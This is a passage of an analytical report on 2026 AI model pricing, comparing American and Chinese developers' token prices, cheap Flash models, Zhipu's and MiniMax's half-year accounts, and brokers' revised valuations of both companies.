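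List prices also distort comparisons because models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic warns that the method it has used since Opus 4.7 can produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. A Chinese model that splits text less finely would have a larger price advantage than the list prices show. Very long inputs could also affect the comparison, since OpenAI's October rates doubled the input price above 272,000 tokens.

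Customers can also divide a job between models. Cursor, which makes coding software, estimated that building a web browser from scratch would cost a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone. Splitting the work between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Cursor's Composer model, which it developed from Moonshot's Kimi, cost $1,339. This example comes from *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), a July article that ChinaTechNews republished from The Next Web. When customers split work this way, model developers compete for each part of the job separately. An expensive American model can still do the planning while a cheaper one, Chinese or American, processes most of the tokens.

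### Why the American companies cut

Chinese competition was the most common explanation for the price cuts. In one week of July, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American companies used through OpenRouter, according to Gordon. The crypto exchange Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by moving more of its staff to Kimi and GLM. The market research company IDC surveyed 260 decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 47% said they used a Chinese model for at least one purpose.

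These figures overstate how much spending moved to Chinese models. Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task, Liu reported. Lower prices explain the difference. If Chinese models processed 57% of tokens at a tenth of the American price, they would collect only about 12% of the spending. OpenRouter's figures also leave out what OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly. The shift still threatened the American companies, since customers might otherwise have paid them several times as much for the work that moved to Chinese models in July.

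OpenAI's July cuts support this explanation. It cut the price of Luna, which competed with cheap models from China and Google, the most, and kept Sol's price unchanged for another three weeks. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentioned pressure from open-weight Chinese models and noted that customers had lately seemed more interested in price than in the best model.

OpenAI instead attributed its cuts to its models becoming cheaper to run. Sol had helped rewrite the software that runs on its chips, cutting the cost of serving the model by 20%, and had designed experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If those gains are separate and apply equally to Luna, they lower its cost by about 30%. That could cover the 20% price cut on Terra but not the 80% cut on Luna. To avoid selling Luna at a loss after the cut, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of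 at least 71% on it beforehand, or other savings. OpenAI also credited years of earlier improvements, and DeepSeek's margin shows that one that high is possible.

Over a longer period, falling costs explain much more. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. OpenAI similarly claimed that Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of a fixed level of ability drops by 47% in three months, almost twice as fast as Daiwa's index fell. The two measures differ because Daiwa tracks the models on sale, which keep improving. But even without a price war, anyone forecasting Zhipu's revenue in the spring should have expected the price of GLM-5.1's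 level of ability to fall steeply.

If Epoch AI's figure is based on the prices customers pay, it could reflect cheaper computing, thinner profit margins or both. It is better evidence of the prices customers came to expect than of what the tokens cost to produce.

Rivalry between the two American companies left the clearest mark on the prices themselves. Four times between September and November, one of them launched a model at exactly the price the other was charging:

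- GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5 at $10 and $50.
- Opus 5.5 matched the discounted GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20.
- GPT-6 Sol matched Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10.
- GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both cost $8 and $40.

None of these prices was close to a Chinese competitor's. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have based the prices of their better models mainly on each other's, while Chinese competition probably had more influence on Luna's price.

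Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the July article cited a Wall Street Journal report that the move to cheaper models threatened their valuations. Lower prices reduce revenue per token just when investors are examining it, but losing customers to a rival looks worse. Some sellers tried to avoid both by keeping their list prices and giving tokens away. Marty Kausas, who runs the customer support company Pylon, estimated that one supplier had given it about $1.6 million of free tokens in 2026 and described the competition as "a bloodbath". Price lists and Daiwa's averages don't include these giveaways, so the prices American customers paid probably fell further than the tables show.

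## Half-year results and the cheap Flash models, August and September 2026

Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times what it had been a year earlier, and MiniMax's was almost four times as high. Both companies grew even faster over the summer. Yet their shares fell steeply in the first days of September, right after Zhipu reported its half-year results. By then the competition had moved to Flash models, which are far cheaper than flagship models and can do much of the same work. Zhipu itself had released one in late August at a tenth of its flagship's price.

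### The first-half accounts

The figures below come from Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* and MiniMax's announcement of the same title. The companies gave the August ARR on their results calls, according to TMTPost. In the comparison with late 2025, revenue for that period is full-year revenue minus first-half revenue.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
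|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB953.9 million ($142 million) | $116.6 million |
| Growth on first half of 2025 | 399.7% | 283.1% |
| Revenue against second half of 2025 | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| API platform (at MiniMax, all business services) | 86.5% of revenue | 63.4% of revenue |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Gross margin a year earlier | 50.0% | 12.1% |
| Research and development | RMB2.13 billion | $296.9 million |
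| Loss | RMB2.07 billion | $358.0 million |
| Adjusted loss | RMB1.96 billion | $293.0 million |
| ARR in August | About $1.6 billion | Over $800 million |

Zhipu's gross margin almost halved, even though selling tokens became more profitable. The cloud platform's margin rose from −0.4% to 24.6%, which Zhipu credits to larger scale, higher prices and cheaper computing. The overall margin fell because the platform grew from 15% of revenue to 86.5%, while the share from installed models, which have a higher margin, shrank. If each business had kept its old margin, that shift alone would have cut the overall margin to 7.6%. The better cloud margin added almost 22 percentage points, and a lower margin on installed models subtracted about three.

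MiniMax's gross margin fell from about 34% in the second half of 2025, a figure implied by its full-year accounts, to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. The year-on-year comparison makes the results look better than they are, because the margin was only 12.1% in the first half of 2025. The company attributes the year-on-year rise to more efficient infrastructure. Huxiu's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) gives a margin of 29.7% for the last quarter of 2025 alone. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue grew by 140% but gross profit by only about 27%.

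MiniMax's shift toward business services should have raised its margin. In the first nine months of 2025, business services had a margin of 69.4% and consumer apps less than 5%. At those rates, the new sales mix would have produced a total margin of about 46%, but the actual figure was 17.9%. Unless the consumer apps were losing money, the margin on business services must have dropped to around 25%, about what Zhipu's platform earned.

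Huxiu names the price war as one of the main causes of the drop in margin and points to M3's halved price. But M3 can't account for much of the drop, because it came out in June, a month before the accounts closed, and cost the same per token as M2.7. Chinese cloud companies had raised their prices in the spring, and MiniMax was selling subscriptions that heavy users could exploit. Both would have reduced the margin even if M3's price hadn't changed.

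Thin margins leave both companies exposed to even a small price cut. If Zhipu's platform had earned 10% less per token, with the same volume and costs, the company's total gross profit would have been a third lower. The same cut across MiniMax's business services would have reduced its total gross profit by about 36%. Zhipu could once have relied on installed models, but by then they contributed only 19% of its gross profit.

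MiniMax had also become more dependent on the Chinese market. Its mainland revenue grew more than fivefold, to $45.7 million, and reached 39.2% of the total, up from 28.2% a year earlier.

Gross profit covered about 12% of research and development spending at Zhipu and 7% at MiniMax. MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, enough for about 27 months of adjusted losses at the first-half rate. Zhipu's RMB3.99 billion would have lasted about a year, not counting the money it raised in July.

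### One month worth half a year

Zhipu's ARR of $1.6 billion means its platform was earning about RMB896 million a month in August, more than the RMB825 million it earned in the whole first half. MiniMax's ARR works out to at least $67 million for the month, more than half of what the company earned between January and June.

Most of the gap comes from timing, as it did in 2025. Zhipu's ARR was only $74 million in January, according to ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The half-year total also includes only two weeks of GLM-5.2 sales.

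Together, the two kinds of figures give a rough idea of Zhipu's monthly revenue. The ARR at the end of March implied about RMB142 million a month. If first-quarter revenue was about RMB260 million, the second quarter must have averaged almost RMB190 million a month. By July, ARR had reached $1 billion, or about RMB560 million a month.

Platform revenue therefore grew by about 85% a month early in the year and about 15% a month in the spring, then more than doubled in early summer. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was at its cheapest during the slow months, which is consistent with the price war slowing Zhipu's growth, though a shortage of computing power would have had the same effect. The summer jump coincided with GLM-5.2 and the suspension of Anthropic's best models. Some of the jump may be due to accounting, if ARR included subscription fees when customers paid them while the accounts spread those fees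 over later months.

Investors had little reason to fear a revenue shortfall in 2026. Even with no further growth, revenue at the August pace would have put both companies far above analysts' spring forecasts. Five months at that rate, plus July and the first half, would give Zhipu about RMB6 billion for 2026, almost twice JP Morgan's March forecast of RMB3.19 billion. MiniMax would take in at least $450 million, even without counting July, compared with an average forecast of $219 million in April.

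The August pace might not last, however, and MiniMax had become more exposed to price cuts. Its managers said that businesses now contributed about 80% of its ARR, well above their share of first-half revenue. If the price those customers paid halved, MiniMax would therefore lose up to 40% of its ARR, compared with 32% if their share had stayed at its first-half level.

### Volume up 40 times, price up 101%

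Zhipu's account of its own prices is the best evidence against a squeeze on revenue. By 31 August, its customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, while the average API price had risen by about 101%. Use of the coding subscription grew more than 23-fold, and its price also rose. Daily active paying users rose by 603%. Zhipu concluded that its growth "did not come at the expense of price".

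Together, though, the two main figures imply much more growth than ARR shows. Forty times the volume at twice the price would multiply revenue by 80 and take ARR from $74 million to almost $6 billion. It reached $1.6 billion, a rise of about 22-fold. If tokens grew 40-fold over the same period, average revenue per token fell by about 46%.

Zhipu's reported 83% price rise in March showed the same discrepancy, probably for a similar reason. Output on the flagship model cost $2.20 per million tokens in December and $4.40 in August, an increase of 100%. The 101% figure therefore looks more like a comparison of list prices than a measure of what customers paid.

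The drop may be smaller than it looks because of when each figure was measured. Zhipu measured volume up to the end of August, just after its new Flash model had drawn record traffic, whereas the ARR covers the whole month. Part of the 40-fold growth may therefore have come too late to add much revenue.

Zhipu's gross margin also suggests customers were not paying twice as much per token. Doubling the price at unchanged costs would have raised the platform's margin from 18.9% in 2025 to about 60%. Zhipu says its computing cost per token had also fallen 80% since the start of the year, and together the two changes would have raised the margin above 90%. The actual margin for the first half was 24.6%. The price increases came in steps between February and April, and some of the savings may have come after June, but timing alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

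A lower price per token is not necessarily bad for Zhipu. If its revenue per token fell by 46% and its cost by 80%, its gross profit on each token doubled, because it passed on only part of its savings and kept the rest. If the savings were that large, the margin in the second-half accounts should rise well above 24.6%.

Customers may not have noticed the higher list prices much either. Zhipu cites Artificial Analysis figures showing that a standard task cost about $0.20 on each of its six flagship releases from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3. Over the same 11 months, the models' score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 32 to 60. If a task costs the same while the price per token doubles, the newer models must be using fewer tokens per task, or more cached ones.

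### How far behind Anthropic

In September, *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, concluded that Chinese AI developers were still far behind American ones in both revenue and profitability. It put the combined ARR of seven Chinese developers at about $10.7 billion, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic.

| Developer | ARR | Gross margin |
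|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | About 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | |
| ByteDance | About $4 billion | |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | |
| Zhipu | $1.6 billion or $1.8 billion | About 26% |
| MiniMax | $800 million | About 18% |
| DeepSeek | $500 million | About 45% |

The margins come from ifeng, and the ARR figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and DeepSeek come from China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The two sources report the same research but give different figures for Zhipu's ARR. ifeng's $1.6 billion matches what Zhipu told investors on its results call. DeepSeek's margin is for the whole company in July and is much lower than the margin on its API alone.

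A developer with a 65% margin can halve its prices and still keep 30% of the new price as gross profit. Unless costs also fell, a 25% price cut would eliminate gross profit on Zhipu's platform, and an 18% cut would do the same at MiniMax. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore cut prices much further than a company with Zhipu's first-half costs.

Low prices explain more of this gap than high costs do. Rhodium found that most leading Chinese models charged between $0.04 and $0.50 for a standardised task, while the most capable Claude models charged about $2 to $4, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). If Zhipu charged $0.20 a task at a 24.6% margin, it would spend about $0.15 on each one. It could earn Anthropic's margin by charging $0.43, less than a quarter of the lowest of those Claude prices. But Zhipu would find it hard to charge that much while DeepSeek and others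 sell models of similar ability for less.

In an October article, Huxiu blames the customers instead. Anthropic sells to software and financial companies, which use AI to speed up their main business and don't mind the price much. Chinese developers sell mostly to manufacturers and wholesalers, which use AI for reports and data entry and often can't recover the cost. Huxiu also notes that developers in China still compete on price even though foreign competitors are largely absent.

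MiniMax's results weaken this argument. It earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China, where it could sell to the same kinds of customers as Anthropic, yet its margin was the lowest in the table. Customers' budgets may well limit what Zhipu can charge in mainland China, but competition from equally good models seems a more likely reason for MiniMax's low margin.

### Four cheap models in about two weeks

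In August, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode. It became the most used model on both, with more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Zhipu then said the model was its own and released it on 26 August as GLM-5.3-Flash. According to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), Chinese-made chips handled every request during the test.

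GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.3, and uses 18 billion of them for each token. Its new design makes long texts much cheaper to process. Zhipu says that it outperforms GLM-5.2, the company's flagship until two weeks earlier, at a tenth of the price.

Eastmoney reported that the model cost a tenth of the flagship's price, or a twentieth during a limited discount. It gave prices of 0.80 yuan for input and 2.80 yuan for output without saying whether these included the discount. They are almost certainly the list prices. The flagship, GLM-5.3, cost $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, or about 9.4 and 29.6 yuan. A tenth of that is 0.94 and 2.96 yuan, and a twentieth is 0.47 and 1.48 yuan. Fortune (2026) reported dollar prices of $0.15 and $0.50, which are also close to a tenth. During the discount, customers in China would have paid about 0.40 and 1.40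 yuan.

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Flash on the same day, and Tencent followed with a light, fast model within the next two weeks. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September. The company said the new model beat V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed, and that some V4-Pro requests would move to V4.1 Flash after 14 September.

DeepSeek had raised its prices only 24 days earlier. The new model reversed much of the increase for customers of its cheaper line:

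| Off-peak price, yuan per million tokens | V4-Flash, before 17 August | V4-Flash, from 17 August | V4.1 Flash, from 10 September | Change on August price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −33% |
| Cached input | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −60% |
| Output | 2 | 4.5 | 4 | −11% |

Peak prices were still twice off-peak prices. Output still cost double what it had in July, so V4.1 Flash was cheap mainly for customers who send a lot of text and get little back, as agents do. Customers who switched from V4-Pro paid 70% less for output. The August price increase had been a way to ration scarce computing, and a more efficient model would also have eased the shortage.

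In the spring, Zhipu had charged more for each better model. Now Zhipu and DeepSeek both offered models that they described as better than a recent flagship, at a much lower price. TMTPost argues that improvement had become a reason for prices to fall. Customers still paid more for flagships, but only for work that a Flash model couldn't do.

### Why tokens can multiply faster than revenue

According to TMTPost, the new models had similar prices for ordinary input and output, but their prices for cached input differed more.

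A hundred of the agent requests from earlier sections would send V4.1 Flash 9 million tokens of cached input and 1 million tokens of new input, and get 200,000 tokens back. Off-peak, the cached input would cost 0.18 yuan, the new input 1 yuan and the output 0.80 yuan, for a total of 1.98 yuan. If none of the input were cached, it would cost 10 yuan and the total would be 10.80 yuan. DeepSeek handles 10.2 million tokens either way, but caching reduces its revenue from them by 82%.

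Even a small change in the cached share affects revenue. If 80% of the input were cached instead of 90%, the job would cost 2.96 yuan. A customer that raises its cached share from 80% to 90%, perhaps by organising its prompts better, pays a third less for the same number of tokens at the same DeepSeek prices. A developer can thus report rapid growth in tokens and much slower growth in revenue. Caching reduces profit less than revenue, because the model has already done most of the processing of cached text.

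The same job costs very different amounts on other models:

| Model | Cost of the job, yuan |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 3.96 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | 8.55 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | About 31 |

Without caching, the job would cost 8.56 yuan on GLM-5.3-Flash, about a fifth less than on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. For agents, GLM-5.3-Flash is probably the more expensive of the two. If Zhipu's cached price was also a tenth of its flagship's, the job with caching would cost about 2.9 yuan on GLM-5.3-Flash, almost 50% more than on V4.1 Flash.

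### When a customer moves to the cheaper model

A customer who spends $100,000 a month on GLM-5.3 and moves all of that work to GLM-5.3-Flash pays Zhipu $10,000 a month. Zhipu keeps the customer and processes the same number of tokens, but loses 90% of the revenue from that customer. The customer would have to use ten times as many tokens to restore it, or twenty times as many at the half-price launch rate.

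Zhipu's gross profit falls by less if the cheaper model earns a better margin. At the platform's 24.6% margin, the customer's original $100,000 produced $24,600 of gross profit. Even if GLM-5.3-Flash cost nothing to run, Zhipu would make only $10,000 from the same tokens, so the customer would have to use about two and a half times as many to match the original profit. At a more realistic margin of 50%, the customer would have to use almost five times as many.

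Releasing the cheap model could still make sense. Zhipu is better off earning $10,000 from a customer than losing that customer to Qwen3.8-Flash or V4.1 Flash. Serving the cheaper model also frees computing power, which Zhipu can sell to someone else while it is short of capacity. Low prices attract work that nobody would have paid flagship prices for. Zhipu says the Ox Alpha test increased total traffic on the testing platforms by more than 20%, so at least some of its tokens were new use.

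Zhipu lost much of that use to rival hosts, because it had also published the model's weights. Rivals began selling GLM-5.3-Flash within hours. According to *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* (张, 2026), an account of research by Epoch AI, 12 of them were offering it on OpenRouter after a day and 26 by 15 September, eight of them at lower prices than Zhipu's. Over those 20 days, the model's total use on OpenRouter grew by 17%, but Zhipu's share fell from 88% to 22% and its daily volume fell by 70%.

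Older models had the same problem. Outside hosts handled about 75% of the GLM-5 tokens on OpenRouter in the 24 hours before 16 September, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). Huxiu reports that hosts of Chinese open-weight models generally pay the developer no licence fee. Epoch AI estimated that only about 8% of customers' spending on DeepSeek's models went to DeepSeek. Moonshot tried to avoid this by requiring hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement to use Kimi K3. It was seeking up to 30% of what the large American cloud companies earned from the model.

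The leak looks larger on OpenRouter than it was across Zhipu's whole business, because OpenRouter's customers can compare every host's price in one place. The US market for platforms that sell access to open-weight models was also still small. Fortune reported that 6.1% of the businesses buying AI through the payments company Ramp paid for such a platform in July, up from 4.5% in January.

Traffic also moved to the next cheap model. According to Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 5 to 11 October, and GLM-5.3-Flash processed 12.2 trillion. GLM-5.3-Flash's traffic was still growing by 26% a week, but V4.1 Flash's was growing by 60%.

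### Why customers can leave so easily

Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud division all accept requests in OpenAI's format. To switch, a developer opens an account with the new supplier and needs to change only the web address, access key and model name in the software. TMTPost notes that the remaining work is to test the new model's accuracy, speed and stability. This testing should take little time if the customer is moving the same open-weight model to a cheaper host.

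The savings can far exceed the cost of this testing. A company that runs the above agent job 1,000 times a day would pay about 31,000 yuan a day with GLM-5.3 and 1,980 yuan with V4.1 Flash off-peak, a difference of about $4,300. One day's saving would pay an engineer for more than a month at $33,000 a year, the salary Zhipu's managers used as an example in March.

This works only if V4.1 Flash can do the job. If it fails so often that a person has to fix the results, the flagship may be cheaper. Switching between two Flash models is just as easy but saves much less, so most of the risk to Zhipu's revenue was in work that customers were still giving to the flagship unnecessarily.

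### The fall on 10 September

On the day DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, Zhipu's shares closed 10.34% lower and MiniMax's 8.98% lower. In early August, both stocks had jumped after DeepSeek warned of higher prices. Together, these moves are good evidence that investors were watching DeepSeek's prices.

MiniMax had gained more than Zhipu in August, but Zhipu lost slightly more in September. V4.1 Flash may have been the greater threat to Zhipu, which had more expensive flagship work to lose and depended on its API for a larger share of revenue. If DeepSeek was right that the model beat V4-Pro, it was probably also better than GLM-5.2, which Artificial Analysis had scored two points below the finished V4-Pro. Its output cost less than a seventh as much. However, a difference of one and a half percentage points in a single day is too small to prove that the model threatened Zhipu more.

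DeepSeek's release accounts for only part of that month's losses. By the close on 11 September, Zhipu had fallen 33.64% since the start of the month and MiniMax 22.98%. Without the fall on the 10th, they would still have lost about 26% and 15%. Investors had been selling Zhipu's shares since it reported fivefold revenue growth. In the days before DeepSeek's announcement, at least one broker had raised its forecasts for Zhipu but lowered its target price.

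## September 2026: analysts raise revenue forecasts and pay less for them

Analysts expected far more revenue from Zhipu after the price cuts than before them. In the spring, JP Morgan had forecast RMB3.19 billion for 2026. By early September, Jefferies, an American investment bank, expected RMB6.91 billion. Near-term forecasts for MiniMax rose too. The only clear cut to expected revenue was JP Morgan's in June, for MiniMax from 2028 onwards. Several brokers still lowered their target prices because they now multiplied expected revenue or profit by a smaller number.

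### Jefferies raises its forecasts and lowers its target

On 6 September, Jefferies raised its forecasts of Zhipu's revenue for 2026 to 2029 by 37% to 119% and reduced its net loss forecasts by 14% to 21%. It also cut its target price from HK$1,299.80 to HK$1,183.79 and kept its hold rating. It now valued the API business at 30 times expected 2026 ARR, down from 50 times, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported.

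That is a 40% cut in the multiple, and TMTPost calculated that ARR has to rise by about 67% (50 ÷ 30 = 1.67) to offset it. At 50 times ARR, Zhipu's August ARR of $1.6 billion would make the API business worth $80 billion. At 30 times, ARR would have to reach $2.67 billion for the same value. Zhipu's managers had told investors to expect $2.4 billion by the end of the year, which was more than Jefferies had expected but less than the $2.67 billion needed.

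The target fell by only 9% because the higher ARR forecast offset most of the effect of the lower multiple. If the API business accounted for the whole valuation and the number of shares did not change, Jefferies must have raised its ARR forecast by about 52%. At the old multiple, that would have lifted the target to about HK$1,970. The higher forecast therefore added about HK$670 a share, and the lower multiple took away about HK$790.

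Jefferies' forecast for 2027 was more cautious than the size of the increases suggests. Jefferies expected Zhipu's revenue that year to be RMB14.85 billion, according to 李's *智谱六连跌失守1000大关，发生了什么？*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. That is less than the API platform alone would bring in over a year at the pace Zhipu was promising for December 2026, an ARR of $2.4 billion, or about RMB16 billion. Either Jefferies thought Zhipu would miss its goal, or it didn't expect the pace to last.

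### Why a dollar of ARR became worth less

Jefferies said it chose a multiple of 30 times ARR to bring Zhipu closer to comparable companies overseas. But the bank also had doubts about how long the revenue would last, what price Zhipu could charge and how much would be left after costs, all of which affect the multiple. For example, if the market pays 30 times profit and a company eventually keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, a valuation of 50 times ARR implies that revenue will grow 6.7-fold. A valuation of 30 times ARR is consistent with fourfold growth at the same profit margin, or with 6.7-fold growth at a 15% margin, which could result from a price war.

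On the first point, Jefferies thought August had been an unusually good month. Zhipu had reopened its coding subscription in late July after a long pause, and it released GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash in August. Zhipu's managers said ARR grew in pulses, whenever new computing power arrived. They also planned to prioritize training the next base model over serving customers, so some demand might go unmet.

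Jefferies expected Zhipu's margins to fall before they improved. It forecast that the cloud platform's gross margin would drop from 24.6% in the first half to 20.2% in the second, and the company's overall margin from 26.4% to 20.9%. Zhipu was bringing new clusters of Chinese-made chips into service, and depreciation on them would start before customers were using all the capacity.

Lower margins alone can't explain why Jefferies cut the multiple to 30. A cut in proportion to the expected fall in cloud margin would have left the multiple at about 41, and even that would be too low if the margin recovered once the clusters were busy. The rest of the cut must reflect the comparison with overseas companies or doubts about growth and future prices.

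Jefferies thought the Chinese model business was too crowded and that customers could switch suppliers cheaply. It preferred Alibaba and ByteDance, which own their computing power and have other ways to make money from a model. Its argument was partly about prices, but its note came four days before DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and more than two weeks before GPT-6 Sol, so it can't have been reacting to September's biggest price cuts. The cheap models already on sale were Zhipu's own GLM-5.3-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash.

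In early September, investors were already paying less than 50 times ARR for Zhipu and MiniMax. Zhipu traded at about 36 times its latest ARR and MiniMax at about 20, while DeepSeek's private valuation was just under 70 times, according to 虎嗅网's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026). The article attributes the differences to strategy and gross margin, and margins account for much of the gap. Dividing each multiple by the company's gross margin gives about 146 times gross profit for Zhipu, 112 for MiniMax and 156 for DeepSeek, using DeepSeek's company-wide margin of about 45%. Investors therefore valued a dollar of gross profit almost equally at Zhipu and DeepSeek, although they valued a dollar of revenue about twice as highly at DeepSeek.

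On 8 September, the second trading day after the Jefferies note, Zhipu closed 10.02% lower at HK$916 and MiniMax lost 5.59%. The news agency Cailian Press, in 东方财富网's *智谱估值中枢被机构下调，港股AI大模型“双雄”齐跌* (2026), linked both falls to the lower multiple for Zhipu. The note can't have started the decline, because Zhipu had fallen every trading day since 1 September. At HK$916, Zhipu's shares were well below Jefferies' new target, and investors were paying about 23 times expected ARR by the bank's method.

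### Two customers with 31% of ARR

Jefferies estimates that two customers each contributed more than $250 million of Zhipu's ARR in August, together making up at least 31% of the total. Zhipu's ten largest customers accounted for about 40% of daily token use.

If one of the two left, Zhipu's ARR would fall by at least 16%, which would remove $7.5 billion of value at 30 times ARR. The loss would be the same if both stayed but negotiated their prices down by half, and almost as large if one moved its work from the flagship to GLM-5.3-Flash.

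These two customers do not seem to have received very large discounts by August. They can't have used more tokens than the ten largest users combined, so they used at most 40% of the total. Since they supplied at least 31% of ARR, they paid at least 78% of the average price per token, assuming both figures cover the same business. Their contracts may have been profitable for Zhipu, but they also gave it more revenue to lose in the next round of price cuts.

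### JP Morgan's lower forecasts for MiniMax

JP Morgan's note of 12 June is the best evidence that a price cut reduced expected revenue. After MiniMax made M3's half price permanent on 8 June, the bank lowered its revenue forecasts for 2028 to 2030 by 5% to 21%, cut its target price from HK$1,100 to HK$400 and downgraded the shares from overweight to neutral, according to now財經's *大行報告丨摩通降稀宇科技評級 大降目標價逾60%*. But it raised its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 by 34% to 74%, so even at MiniMax it expected volume to outweigh the lower price in those years.

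JP Morgan's target for MiniMax fell by 64%, three times as much as the largest cut to the revenue forecasts. By July, the bank was valuing MiniMax on its expected 2030 profit. If it also did so in June, the target was as sensitive to prices as Zhipu's had been in the spring. At a profit margin of 20%, prices 12.7% lower than expected would cut profit by 64%.

JP Morgan argued that no developer willingly lowers its price while demand exceeds the supply of computing power, so MiniMax must have cut its price because it found that customers would not pay extra for M3. Zhipu, meanwhile, had doubled its API prices and kept growing. The bank's price targets valued Zhipu at 57 times expected 2027 sales and MiniMax at 29 times, according to Wallstreetcn.

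The argument fits MiniMax, which withdrew a price increase within about a week, but it does not hold in general. DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% during the same shortage and still seems to have earned a high margin. In August, JP Morgan itself concluded that DeepSeek could have been charging more all along.

### The multiple after Kimi K3

By July, JP Morgan's target for MiniMax had fallen further, to HK$240. On 21 July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the bank cut the multiple it applied to both companies' expected 2030 earnings from 30 to 20 (兰, 2026, *Kimi K3发布加剧行业竞争，摩根大通下调智谱、MiniMax目标价*). Zhipu's target fell from HK$2,400 to HK$1,600 and MiniMax's from HK$240 to HK$160.

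Both targets and the multiple fell by exactly a third, so JP Morgan seems to have left its profit forecasts almost unchanged. Its reason for cutting the multiple was that Chinese developers were releasing better models so quickly that none could keep a technical lead for long, which is competition over quality rather than price.

### What DeepSeek's price increase was worth to MiniMax

JP Morgan raised its price targets for MiniMax and Zhipu on 16 August, the day before DeepSeek's higher prices took effect, but kept the multiple at 20. The bank raised its revenue forecasts for MiniMax by 11% to 21% for 2027 to 2030 and left 2026 unchanged, according to 董's *摩根大通：GLM-5.3升级+DeepSeek提价重塑中国AI，上调智谱与MiniMax目标价*. It attributed the higher forecasts to MiniMax's new video model, H3, and to DeepSeek's price increase, which it said would help MiniMax keep customers and charge more.

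If DeepSeek's price increase accounts for all the extra forecast revenue, its old prices had been reducing MiniMax's expected revenue by roughly 10% to 17%. The true figure is lower because H3 accounts for part of the gain.

Share price targets rose by more than revenue forecasts, because when a company raises its prices and its costs don't rise, most of the extra revenue becomes profit. MiniMax's target rose by 62.5%, from HK$160 to HK$260, although none of its revenue forecasts rose by more than 21%. Zhipu's target rose by 12.5%, to HK$1,800, on revenue forecasts that were 6% to 10% higher.

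JP Morgan warned that MiniMax's gain depended on a competitor's decision and could be reversed. At least part of it was reversed 25 days later, when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash at lower prices. The bank wanted MiniMax's next model, M3.1, to be either much more capable or clearly better value, because M3 had no obvious advantage in ability or cost.

### Other brokers

The Chinese broker Huatai Securities made almost the same change as Jefferies. It raised its revenue forecasts for Zhipu but lowered the multiple it applies to 2029 sales from 27 to 20, according to TMTPost. The 2029 forecast would have to rise by 35% to offset the lower multiple.

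Goldman Sachs first rated Zhipu on 10 July, giving it a neutral rating and a target price of HK$1,880. It considered Zhipu the most competitive of the model developers but thought the shares, up about 1,600% since the listing, were already fairly priced, according to 中财网's *智谱港股一度大跌9.7% 高盛称其12个月估值已达合理水平* (2026). It kept the neutral rating after GLM-5.3 came out in August.

Goldman was more worried about the cheap end of the market. 赵 reported in *高盛点评Kimi K3* that, after K3's release, Goldman predicted continued pressure on prices and margins for models costing around 10 to 20 cents per million tokens, averaged over input and output. Chinese developers had just raised a lot of money and could afford to subsidise their customers. By the same measure, MiniMax's M3 cost 22 cents, just above this range, and GLM-5.2 cost 90 cents.

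On 5 October, Goldman upgraded Zhipu to buy but lowered its price target by just over 3%, to HK$1,560. The shares had fallen 70% from their high, which improved the balance of risk and reward. Goldman also raised its forecast of year-end ARR from $2.7 billion to $3.2 billion and its revenue forecasts for 2026 to 2028 by 3% to 12%, now財經 reported. Part of the improvement came from revenue-sharing agreements with large technology companies, which took effect in October and had a relatively high margin. But Goldman expected heavier research spending and increased its forecast of Zhipu's 2026 loss to RMB5.1 billion.

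Goldman raised its revenue forecasts even after OpenAI halved the price of its Sol model. However, its share price target for Zhipu fell by about 18% per dollar of expected ARR. If Zhipu issued shares in the meantime, that would explain part of the fall.

| Date | Broker and company | Revenue forecasts | Multiple | Target price, HK$ |
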